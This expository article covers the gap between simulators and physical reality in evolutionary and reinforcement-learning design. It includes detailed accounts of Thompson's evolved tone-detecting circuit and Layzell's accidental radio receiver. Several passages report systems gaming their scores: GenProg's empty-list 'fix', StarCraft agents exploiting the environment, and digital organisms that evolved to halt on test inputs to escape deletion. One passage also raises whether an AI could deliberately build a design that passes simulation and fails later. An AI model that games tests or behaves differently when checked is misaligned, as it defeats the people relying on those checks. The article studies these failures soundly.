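# How designers exploit the gap between simulators and physical reality

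## Simulators, what they leave out, and why search finds it

A simulator is a program or test rig that stands in for the real world when someone evaluates a design. Aircraft manufacturers, chip designers and robotics laboratories all use simulators because a simulated trial costs little and breaks nothing. A computer can also run thousands of trials in the time one physical trial takes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), adds that simulated trials are repeatable, so two control programs can be tested under exactly the same conditions, which is impossible on a real robot.

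No simulator is exact. The reality gap is the difference between how a design behaves in the simulator and how it behaves when built. Part of this gap is deliberate, because simulators use abstractions, which are simplified descriptions that leave out some of the physics. A digital circuit simulator, for example, treats the voltage on a wire as 0 or 1, although a real voltage varies continuously and takes time to change. Aljalbout and colleagues also define a narrower performance gap, the difference between the score a control program earns in simulation and the score it earns in reality. This gap can be small even when the simulator is wrong in many respects, as long as the design does not depend on what the simulator gets wrong.

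Search tends to break that condition. The term covers any automatic method that proposes many designs and keeps those with the best scores. One common form is the evolutionary algorithm, which copies, mutates and recombines the best-scoring designs over many generations. The formula that scores each design is called the fitness function. Another form is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Since the 1990s, researchers using these methods have repeatedly found exploits, which are behaviours that score highly because of an error or omission in the simulator or test.

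Much of the evidence is anecdotal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 stories, many of them about exploits, drawn from 90 submissions by researchers who were asked for surprising results from evolutionary algorithms. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from other branches of machine learning. The collections show that exploits occur in many kinds of system, but not how often, because people sent in what had surprised them and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened.

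### Where the errors come from

Robot simulators leave out a good deal of physical reality. Aljalbout and colleagues give the battery as an example. A motor's torque scales with the voltage it receives, and a real battery's voltage sags under load and varies with temperature and age. Few simulators include this, so a simulated robot can swing a leg harder than the real one. The omission matters little when the robot moves gently and most at the limit of its performance, which is where a search for the fastest gait is likely to end up.

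Contact between objects is a harder case, because simulators usually include it in simplified form. Real surfaces deform under pressure and alternate between sticking and slipping. MuJoCo, a physics engine (a program that computes motion and collisions) widely used in robotics, lets bodies sink slightly into each other, which makes the equations smoother and easier to solve. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes this as harmless for many tasks and useful for some, such as modelling a rubber fingertip. In a tight assembly, however, the simulated part can slide into place where the real part would jam. Watching the animation is a poor way to catch such errors because, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, simplified contact and coarse time steps can produce motion that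 looks plausible but does not match real dynamics.

The coarse time steps cause a separate kind of error, numerical approximation. Real motion is continuous, but a simulator advances it in steps and can miss what happens between them. The program calculates the forces at one instant, moves everything as if forces and velocities stayed constant for a short interval, and repeats. The simplest rule of this kind, the Euler method, goes wrong even for a weight on a frictionless spring, whose energy should stay constant. If one full swing lasts about 6.3 seconds and each step is a tenth of a second, the Euler method multiplies the energy by 1.01 at every step, and after ten seconds the simulated weight has 2.7 times the energy it started with. Steps of a hundredth of a second reduce the surplus to about 10 percent but require ten times as much computing. Better methods exist, but greater accuracy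 still takes more computing time.

A simulator with the right equations can still make wrong predictions if its parameters are wrong. For example, it may use the correct law of friction with the wrong coefficient for a particular floor. Some parameters are hard to measure, and some change as parts wear.

*Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing simulator parameters that compensate for physics the simulator omits, even if they differ from the measured values. In its analysis of a standard feedback controller, the simulation's limited frequency changes the system's effective inertia, and an adjusted parameter can offset the change. This correction presumably holds for behaviour close to what the engineers matched. A search that tries very different motions could leave that range, where the adjusted value may be worse than the measured one.

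Finally, every automatic trial needs a rule for what counts as success, and that rule may not match real success. *Physical AI* describes a program that counts a robot's insertion of a part as successful as soon as the part reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. Better equations of motion would not fix this. Someone has to compare the rule with physical outcomes and rewrite it.

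### Two directions of mismatch

These errors can go in two directions. In one, something works in the simulator that is impossible in reality, such as the spring that gains energy from nothing. A simulated mechanism that vibrates can turn that energy into motion.

Lehman and colleagues report a 1997 case in which Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the system slows it by applying pressure to the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but the algorithm almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. These solutions produced forces so large that their stored values rolled over to zero. Because the fitness function rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, the huge forces received a perfect score.

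Reality can also contain an effect that the simulator lacks. Two wires that run side by side on a chip act as a small capacitor, so when one switches from 0 to 1, it induces a brief pulse in the other. A simulator that models only 0 and 1 leaves out this pulse. In the built circuit, the coupling may cause a failure, help the circuit work, or make it do something extra that never appears in any simulated run.

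The kind of error in a simulator does not determine whether the simulated robot can do too much or too little. Omitting a battery model, for example, lets the robot do too much, as do errors that give it free energy.

Simulated scores can steer a search toward effects that exist only in the simulator, but not toward physical effects that the simulator leaves out. A design that gains free energy in simulation scores higher, so the search keeps it. If the simulator doesn't model coupling between wires, a design whose wires would couple scores the same as one whose wires would not, and the search arrives at coupling only by accident. Omitted effects can shape a design systematically if the search runs on the physical object or if the designer knows about them from another source. Dharna and colleagues explain that a circuit evolved on real hardware could use electromagnetic interference because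 the trials took place in a physical medium.

Either direction can lead to a false pass, meaning a design that passes in the simulator but fails or does harm in reality. If a design depends on free energy, the first physical trial will usually expose the problem, because the design won't perform as predicted. If the built object has an additional behaviour, it may still perform as predicted, so a trial that measures only that performance can miss the additional behaviour.

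### A wrong simulator and a wrong goal

Some of the anecdotes show a different failure, in which the simulator is accurate but the goal is badly worded. Two examples come from Lehman and colleagues' collection. In the first, an evolutionary algorithm designed a system of lenses that met the formal specification and beat two previously published families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In the second, a program-repair system called GenProg had to fix faulty sorting software, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order.

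Imagining the finished product helps distinguish these failures. Nothing in the story suggests that the optics of the thick lens were wrong, so a manufacturer who could make it would have a working lens that nobody wants. The repaired program returns an empty list on every computer. In both cases the product would behave as it did in the test, and the fault lies in what the researchers asked for. Feldt's goal was sensible, but the simulator computed the wrong consequence, and the brakes would have torn an aircraft apart.

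Published classifications do not always divide cases this way. Lehman and colleagues have one category for "misspecified fitness functions" and another, "unintended debugging", for faults in software or hardware. The first includes a search by William Punch and a group of physicists for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at a single point in space, and the physicists' energy model scored this as excellent. By the test of the finished product, this is a simulator error, because the physicists did want low energy and the model wrongly assigned it to this arrangement. After they patched the model, the search returned results that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

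Dharna and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a flawed reward and a flawed environment, but call the line between them necessarily fuzzy, since the two together specify the task. In one of their cases, agents trained to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to leave the area where the learning program controlled their units. The game's fairly competent built-in computer player then fought for them. Because the researchers changed the rules at the edge of that area, the case counts as a flaw in the environment. If the researchers had instead subtracted points for leaving, Dharna and colleagues write, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward. Imagining a finished product does not help here, because the game does not represent anything outside itself.

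The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different repairs, with a better energy model correcting the physics of carbon and a limit on thickness ruling out the impractical lens.

### Why picking the best score picks error

A simulator can mislead a designer even without a major bug. Suppose each design's simulated score equals its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This simulator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero across all designs.

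Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 designs therefore scores 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 on average.

Quality and error contribute to the score in the same way and have the same spread, so a high score is on average half quality and half error. Of the 4.6 points, about 2.3 are error. If the spreads differ, the expected share of error is

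σ²(error) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error)),

where σ² is the variance of each part. An engineer who takes the winning score at face value will build the design and find half of the promised quality missing. The shortfall grows with the number of designs tried:

| Designs tried | Best score, on average | Of which error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

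Selection still helps in this example. A design picked at random has a true quality of 0 on average, and the winner of 1,000 has 2.3. The truly best of the 1,000 would have about 3.2, but the errors usually keep us from identifying it.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a study of decision analysis, in which managers estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. They showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest favours estimates that happen to be too high. The related term in robotics is simulation optimization bias, which Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) define in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* for control programs trained on randomly varied simulators.

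The effect is noticeable with very few options. For three options of equal true value and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move apart, since a clearly superior option will usually be chosen despite the errors. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the original paper showed it shrinking too fast because of a simulation error, which a reader, Tim Nieman, had pointed out. The expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are 1.0 apart, and 0.21, not 0.05, when they are 2.0 apart.

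Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with prior knowledge of such options. In the example of the 1,000 designs, this means halving every score. The engineer's expectations are then right on average, but the same design still ranks first because the order of the scores doesn't change.

The order becomes a problem when errors are unequal, as they often are in simulators. Suppose that in the same example one design in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score. A batch of 1,000 designs then has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such design. If it does, that design will almost certainly win, since the best of the others scores only about 4.6, but its true quality will be close to that of a design picked at random. With 10,000 designs, the chance of including one exceeds 99.9 percent. More search, which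 improved the winner in the original example, here makes the winner more likely to be worth little.

Unlike ordinary measurement noise, simulator errors also repeat. A second run with the same settings contains the same error, so averaging many runs does not remove it. An evolutionary algorithm copies the design that triggered the bug, and later generations can enlarge the advantage. *Physical AI* suggests a quick check, which is to replay a sample of successful behaviours with a smaller time step, stricter numerical tolerances or slightly different contact parameters, and discard those that stop working. This should catch many numerical artefacts, but it cannot reveal an effect that the simulator omits at every setting.

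### Blind search and strategic designers

Blind search responds to scores and has no model of the simulator or the tester. Evolution lacks foresight, as Lehman and colleagues put it, yet its results can look calculated. Charles Ofria, studying self-copying computer programs, tried to prevent them from evolving faster replication by testing every mutant in a separate environment and deleting those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Replication speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. Mutants that happened to halt on those inputs escaped deletion, and their descendants filled the population.

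A strategic designer models the simulator and takes its errors into account when choosing designs. For example, an engineer who knows that the simulated contact is too soft might leave extra room around a part so that the real one will not jam. Someone could also use this knowledge to design a part that passes in simulation and jams later. Whether an AI system could produce such a false pass on purpose is a separate question from how often blind search produces one by accident.

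## Thompson's evolved tone-detecting circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that tells two audio tones apart. He used no simulator and tested every candidate on a real chip. The final circuit, one of the best-known results of evolutionary design, worked but depended on physical effects that the usual digital description of the chip leaves out. Thompson's paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, documents the details closely, but retellings have changed some of them.

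### The chip and the task

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit can be changed after it leaves the factory. It contains an array of small units called cells and a memory whose bits determine which operation each cell performs and which neighbours it exchanges signals with. Loading new bits therefore produces a new circuit. Thompson (1995) had already compared this memory to a genotype, an organism's hereditary information, because an algorithm can alter the bits and select among the resulting circuits according to how they behave.

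For the tone experiment, Thompson used a trial version of the XC6216, a Xilinx FPGA with 64 × 64 cells. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. It can also pass a signal from one neighbour to another. He used only a 10 × 10 corner of the array, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits describes a complete candidate circuit. The algorithm could try any string without damaging the chip, because every connection runs in one direction and no setting can join two outputs.

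The input was a square wave, a signal that jumps between a low and a high voltage. Its frequency was either 1 kHz (1,000 cycles per second) or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. With a clock, which emits pulses at a steady rate, a circuit could easily tell the tones apart by counting the pulses in each cycle. It could also use a resistor and a capacitor, which together take a predictable time to charge. Each cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so a signal could travel through all 100 cells in half a microsecond. A cycle of the 10 kHz tone lasts 100 microseconds, 200 times as long, and a cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts 1,000 microseconds. According to Thompson, many people thought that no arrangement of the 100 cells could distinguish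 the tones.

### Five thousand generations

The algorithm started with 50 random strings. For each one, the computer reset the chip to clear any trace of the previous trial, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts of tone. Five bursts were at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in a new random order for each trial. An integrator, an analogue circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each burst.

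The fitness function gave a circuit a higher score the more its average output voltage differed between the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The sign of the difference did not matter, so a circuit could get the top score by outputting the high voltage for either tone.

The algorithm copied the best circuit of each generation unchanged into the next. It filled the other 49 places with offspring of parents chosen by rank, with the top circuit expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. In 70 percent of cases it combined two parents by joining the first part of one string to the last part of the other. It also made an average of 2.7 random changes to each new string.

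The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored above zero. The search exploited this difference in the test equipment and got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson fixed the problem by weighting the readings for the two tones differently, by less than 1 percent, so that copying the input scored zero. He had also tried scoring only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. Those experiments failed, and he concluded that the score must reward very small improvements.

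An oscilloscope showed how the best circuit's output changed over the run:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high at 1 kHz, still roughly a copy of the input at 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 volts at 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high at 1 kHz and mostly low at 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
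| 2,800 | Low at 1 kHz and high at 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct for both tones, without spikes |
| 5,000 | No further visible change |

Between generations 1,400 and 2,800 the high and low outputs swapped, which did not affect the score because it did not depend on the sign of the difference between them. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the trials. At five seconds each, 250,000 trials take about 14 and a half days. They covered a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible 1,800-bit strings.

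The intermediate circuits already behaved in ways that digital logic does not allow. At generation 220, when the output was high, its voltage rippled just below the normal high level, too fast for the chip's logic to follow. Thompson writes that by generation 2,550 the waveforms would have looked "utterly absurd" to a digital designer.

Physically, a logic gate is a few transistors with high gain, so a small change in the input voltage produces a large change in the output voltage. If engineers connect gates according to certain rules, each output swings quickly to one extreme and stays there, and they can treat it as 0 or 1. Thompson's algorithm did not enforce these rules. The final circuit has many feedback loops, in which a cell's output travels back to its own input, and the voltages in these loops may not settle. The circuit's output looks digital because a steady high and a steady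 low earned the best score, not because the circuit works digitally inside.

### What the circuit consisted of

To learn which cells mattered, Thompson first deleted from the diagram every cell and wire without a path to the output. About half remained. A program then picked a cell at random, clamped its output at a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness again. If the circuit did worse, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place and went on to another.

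When Thompson clamped certain cells in the top-left corner to constant values one at a time, the effects were too slight to measure, but clamping them all together noticeably harmed performance. In these cases he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes to check for occasional spikes. He found that only 32 cells affected the output, and that he could clamp all the others at once without changing it.

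Several of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without hurting performance had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner caused occasional unwanted pulses, or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one at the bottom right severely damaged performance, even though no other cell received the result it computed. Two active connections did pass through that cell.

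Thompson inferred that these cells affected their immediate neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring. He suggested that the route might be the power supply, since a cell that switches draws current and can slightly change the voltage available to the cells around it, or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts of the chip. The paper does not establish which, if either, was responsible.

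Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later spent months analysing the circuit. Gordon and Bentley report in their review, *On Evolvable Hardware*, that the two called its workings "bizarre" and that some of the mechanisms remained unexplained. The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. Within 200 nanoseconds of that moment, it reached the correct level, which depended on how long the input had been high. Yet Thompson and Layzell could detect no activity in the circuit while the input was high. Its power consumption dropped to the idle level, and every internal signal they could monitor stayed constant.

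Something on the chip must have changed steadily during that interval, because the circuit responded to its length. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance, an unintended store of a little charge, was slowly charging or discharging. They made more progress with the unconnected cells, which all lay beside or on the paths of signals whose delays were critical. Changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells. This explained what the cells influenced, but the origin of the timing remained unknown.

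### How far the circuit depended on its conditions

During evolution, the chip's case was at 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature, the final circuit's output stayed at 5 volts for any input above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any input below 1.6 kHz, although the algorithm had tested it only close to 1 and 10 kHz.

Thompson then warmed the case to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts at 43 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts at 23.5 °C. The circuit had no time reference apart from the behaviour of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays vary with temperature. Thompson thought no one could reasonably expect the circuit to work perfectly outside the 10-degree range that occurred during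 evolution.

Thompson also tested whether the circuit had come to rely on peculiarities of its particular piece of silicon by loading the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had scored highest in the old region lost about 7 percent of its fitness. Another circuit came within 0.1 percent of perfect fitness in the new region, and after 100 more generations the search recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this population back, its best circuit again lost some fitness, but another one worked perfectly there.

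Running the circuit in a different region of the same chip is a fairly mild test, because both regions come from the same manufacturing batch, share a power supply, and are at nearly the same temperature.

Thompson's circuit performed worse when he and Layzell loaded it onto a second chip in later work. The 1996 paper does not report such a test. Thompson had raised the possibility that the circuit would fail on another, nominally identical chip, but he investigated this by moving the circuit across the chip he had. Popular accounts usually say that the circuit did not work on other chips, which is an exaggeration if it means total failure. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) correctly states that it did not run reliably on other FPGAs of the same type.

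Damn Interesting's popular version differs from the paper in two other details. It gives the number of working cells as 37, while the paper gives 32. It also says that disabling any one of five unconnected cells stopped the circuit from telling the tones apart, but Thompson found that clamping some of the unconnected cells had very little effect.

A different circuit, evolved 25 years later, did fail outright on other chips. Researchers had largely stopped this work after Xilinx withdrew the XC6200 series, because they needed to know what each configuration bit did and manufacturers had begun to keep that secret. Hobbyists and researchers later reverse-engineered a newer FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used it to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces regular pulses without any input. When they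 loaded the result onto three more chips of the same model, two produced no measurable output and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency.

Temperature also had drastic effects. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to zero. Normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled. After they refrigerated it at 7 °C, the chip had to warm up for several minutes before the oscillator ran normally again.

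Chips of the same model differ little by ordinary standards. A simple oscillator that the same researchers designed by hand ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz on four chips, a spread of about 6 percent. Variation that only changes the speed of a conventional circuit can evidently stop an evolved one from working. But the evolved oscillator may have been unusually fragile, since it was already unstable on the chip it evolved on, where its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues were still trying to reproduce Thompson's tone detector when they published.

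### Why engineers would not have designed it

The gap in this case is between the chip and the digital model that an engineer would normally use to check a design. Thompson's search did not exploit a simulator, because none was used in the scoring. Thompson and Layzell later simulated the finished circuit with many different combinations of delays and stray capacitances, but none of the simulations reproduced the successful behaviour. A version built from separate small chips, with similar relative delays, did not work either.

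An engineer who trusted the simulation would have rejected a circuit that worked, so this is not a case of a dangerous design passing a test. It does show that effects missing from a digital model can determine what a chip does, and people who deliberately tamper with chips can also exploit such effects.

Thompson argues that to design a circuit like this one on paper, a person would have to consider the equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at every stage of the work. This is impractical, so engineers use a model that omits much of this detail, and they restrict the designs they consider. They divide the system into parts small enough to understand and limit how the parts can affect each other so that the interactions also remain understandable. They then treat each group of parts as a single unit and repeat the procedure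 at a larger scale.

Digital design is the most successful example. Gordon and Bentley describe how it works. Designers allow enough time, usually with a clock, for every voltage to settle at one extreme before another part of the circuit uses it. The manufacturer guarantees that the gates will behave as perfect 0s and 1s within stated limits of temperature and supply voltage. A design that follows the rules works on any chip of that type, and an engineer can predict its behaviour without knowing anything about the individual chip.

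Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesized in *Explorations in design space* that these restrictions confine conventional methods to limited regions of all possible circuits and leave most of the rest unexplored. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the tone detector used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he conceded that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. But nobody could tell from the circuit's diagram how it would behave on another chip or on a hot day.

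### Attempts to make evolved circuits portable

Thompson proposed to solve this by testing each candidate circuit under more varied conditions. Each candidate would run on about ten chips at once instead of one, and the chips would come from different production batches so that they differed as much as possible. Small electric heat pumps would keep them at different temperatures, and the supply voltage would vary too. A candidate's score would depend on how well it did under all the conditions. Thompson was hopeful but noted that success was uncertain, since no set of trials can include every combination of conditions.

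Thompson later built equipment, which he called the Evolvatron, to test circuits under a range of operating conditions. Gordon and Bentley report an experiment in which he and Layzell scored circuits this way on a task similar to the original, but with a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used the clock, and it behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as on the hardware.

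The score did not require a digital design. The varied trials plausibly pushed the search towards behaviour that the digital model describes correctly, because a circuit that has to work on every chip can make little use of an effect that varies between them. But the experiment introduced a steady clock at the same time, so circuits no longer needed to get their timing from stray physical effects. The clock alone might have produced a digital solution. The simulation also showed many transient signals, which Thompson took as a hint that evolution can produce digital circuits of a kind that human designers would not normally consider.

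Other researchers restricted the designs themselves. A group at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved circuits in a logic simulator, partly because their target chip would wear out after roughly 10,000 reprogrammings. Gordon and Bentley explain that the group allowed no feedback loops. Without loops, a circuit cannot depend on the exact timing of its gates, and its final output on the chip matches the simulation after a short delay. This restriction makes circuits portable almost automatically, but it rules out the feedback loops that Thompson's circuit relied on.

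A third approach, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, combines two existing methods: extrinsic evolution, which scores candidates in a simulator, and intrinsic evolution, which scores them on hardware. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) describe it in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*. They doubted that Thompson's plan was enough, because a circuit that works on every chip in the laboratory may still fail on the next one. They also wanted to be able to simulate the result. Without a simulation, engineers cannot explore how a circuit behaves outside the conditions in which it evolved, which matters a great deal for space equipment.

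They tried to evolve an AND gate for a chip whose switches connect individual transistors rather than ready-made gates. They simulated it in SPICE, a standard program that calculates continuous voltages and currents and is thus much more detailed than a model of 0s and 1s. Each run had 30 candidates and lasted 30 generations. They did about 20 runs in simulation only, about 20 on hardware only, and five with each of two methods that mixed simulation and hardware.

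SPICE was not detailed enough to prevent mismatches. Of the two best circuits from simulation, the one with the higher simulated score did not work on the chip, but the other did. A circuit from the hardware runs worked on the chip but gave the wrong output in SPICE. Stoica and colleagues present these as examples and do not give a failure rate. Possible causes in the simulation include simplified models and missing information about how the chip was made. Hardware trials can also give misleading results because charge left behind by one candidate can affect the next, so a circuit may do well in a rapid series of tests but badly when tested alone.

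In the first mixed method, every candidate ran both in SPICE and on the chip, and its score was the average of the two results. In the second, each candidate ran in only one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. A circuit that worked only on the chip could score well in one generation by being tested there, but if its descendants inherited the flaw, a SPICE trial would eventually expose it. The chance of five chip trials in a row is about 3 percent.

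Both methods succeeded. The researchers tested the six best circuits from the last generation in both settings, and the responses were similar in all the mixed experiments. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from ten runs on a single small gate. Because circuits must work in the simulator, the method also rules out using physics that the simulator lacks, which Thompson found most promising.

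A chip that matches its simulation under one set of conditions may not match it under others. NASA Tech Briefs describes an AND gate, evolved for 27 °C, whose output contained a spurious response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C. Evolving a new gate for 180 °C solved the problem. In a later paper, *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet manufactured a chip from a circuit layout designed by evolution, so how robust and portable such circuits could be remained an open question.

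In a variant of the mixed experiments, Stoica and colleagues rewarded disagreement between hardware and simulation instead of agreement, for example by dividing a circuit's score on hardware by its score in simulation. Preliminary runs produced circuits that gave the expected output on the chip and failed in SPICE. Designers can thus use blind search to produce a mismatch between simulator and reality deliberately, if the search's score includes results from both. Inverting the ratio would reward circuits that work in the simulator and fail on the chip, but the researchers do not report trying this.

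## An evolved oscillator that turned out to be a radio receiver

Thompson's circuit depended on physical effects inside its chip, but some circuits in a later experiment depended on equipment elsewhere in the room. Paul Layzell, who had helped Thompson analyse his circuit, ran the experiment at the University of Sussex, using an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillators. Half of the runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without generating a signal of their own, apparently by picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them. Layzell and his colleague Jon Bird described the results in 2002 in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*.

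### The evolvable motherboard

Layzell ran the experiment on a device he had built, the evolvable motherboard. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998) explains that FPGAs were awkward for studying evolved circuits, because test equipment cannot reach most of the cells inside the chip and nearly all commercial models offered only digital building blocks. The motherboard is a circuit board with a triangular grid of wires and about 1,500 electronic switches that can join them. Researchers plug in the components they want to study, from single transistors to complete integrated circuits. The switch settings determine how the components connect. There are about 10⁴²⁰ possible combinations, and a computer sets all the switches in less than a millisecond.

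Each switch also has about 50 ohms of resistance and a little capacitance and inductance, so the algorithm can use the switches as components. Layzell saw this in an early experiment with a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. He started the search with a poor design of his own. Over 470 generations its score tripled, mainly because the algorithm connected one pin of the transistor to the 0-volt line through several switches at once, which lowered the resistance of that path.

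### An oscillator without capacitors

A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a resistor and a capacitor. Lower frequencies need larger resistors or capacitors, and large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them externally at extra cost. Layzell wanted to know whether an evolutionary algorithm could produce an oscillator of a precise frequency without capacitors. He gave it ten transistors and a target of 25 kHz.

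Loops of logic gates tend to oscillate on their own, but a network of transistors does so only if its voltages and currents fall within narrow ranges. A random network almost never meets this condition. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation in preliminary experiments, the search did not get started. He therefore also rewarded any output signal, even noise, in proportion to its amplitude.

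After loading each circuit, the computer waited 5 milliseconds and then took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds. The whole sample covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A frequency-to-voltage converter, which responded to any signal above 10 millivolts, supplied the frequency readings. For signals above 60 Hz the fitness function was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

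where a is the average amplitude, f the average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and k the converter's constant. At or below 60 Hz the score was simply a, so that a circuit could not earn frequency points from the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

The function rewarded a strong signal, a frequency close to 25 kHz, and a steady frequency. The last bracket is largest at 25 kHz and falls to zero at 0 and 50 kHz. The ratio f_min / f_max measures steadiness. If a circuit's readings average 25 kHz and range from 24 to 26 kHz, it gets 92 percent of the available frequency points. If they have the same average but range from 10 to 40 kHz, it gets 25 percent.

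### How a receiver earned a high score

The fitness function rewarded amplitude, so it favoured amplifiers, which enlarge any signal that reaches their input. If part of the circuit acts as an antenna, those signals include radio waves, which the laboratory's computers were emitting. The converter could register a wave amplified to more than 10 millivolts, so the circuit could earn points for frequency as well as amplitude. Its output then needed to stay steady for only 2 milliseconds.

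The copper tracks printed on the motherboard served as the antenna. They led to an open programmable switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. A passing radio wave induces only a tiny voltage in a track, which a lower resistance would have drained away. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, a New Scientist report by Graham-Rowe (2002), adds that exhaustive tests identified one long track as the antenna.

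Nobody planned this arrangement. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) seemed to say that the researchers had set it up, but the journal's editors had introduced that error and published a correction. Nobody knows how the search arrived at the antenna, though Bird told Graham-Rowe that a single mutation had probably made reception possible. The algorithm was already giving amplifiers points for noise, so such a mutation would have improved circuits that it was keeping anyway.

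### What the researchers found when they looked

The receivers were identifiable on an oscilloscope because their signals measured only 10 to 50 millivolts and their frequency fluctuated rapidly, which the 2-millisecond sample had missed. Such inputs could be so sensitive that, in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed high while the person remained there. It fell if the person was electrically grounded.

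This is good evidence for a very sensitive input. The evidence that the signals came from the computers is weaker, because Bird and Layzell do not describe switching the computers off to see whether the output disappeared. They write that some circuits "seem" to have amplified radio signals but do not say how many, while New Scientist and other popular accounts describe a single circuit. Dharna and colleagues describe a "near-perfect" score in their retelling, but the original paper only calls the scores high and gives no figures.

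Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, with a frequency within 1 percent of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, no one had previously evolved an oscillator on hardware that reached its target frequency. They could not fully explain how these circuits worked. Thompson had evolved a slow oscillator in simulation that combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, but a typical circuit from Layzell's runs did not use this method. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. When the researchers simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, the circuits did not oscillate.

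Dependence on individual components, at least, was familiar from other work. *Evolution in Materio* (Harding, Miller and Rietman, 2006) describes an oscillator that Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved on an FPGA. Its frequency shifted slightly when it ran on another chip.

### Other equipment that became part of the circuit

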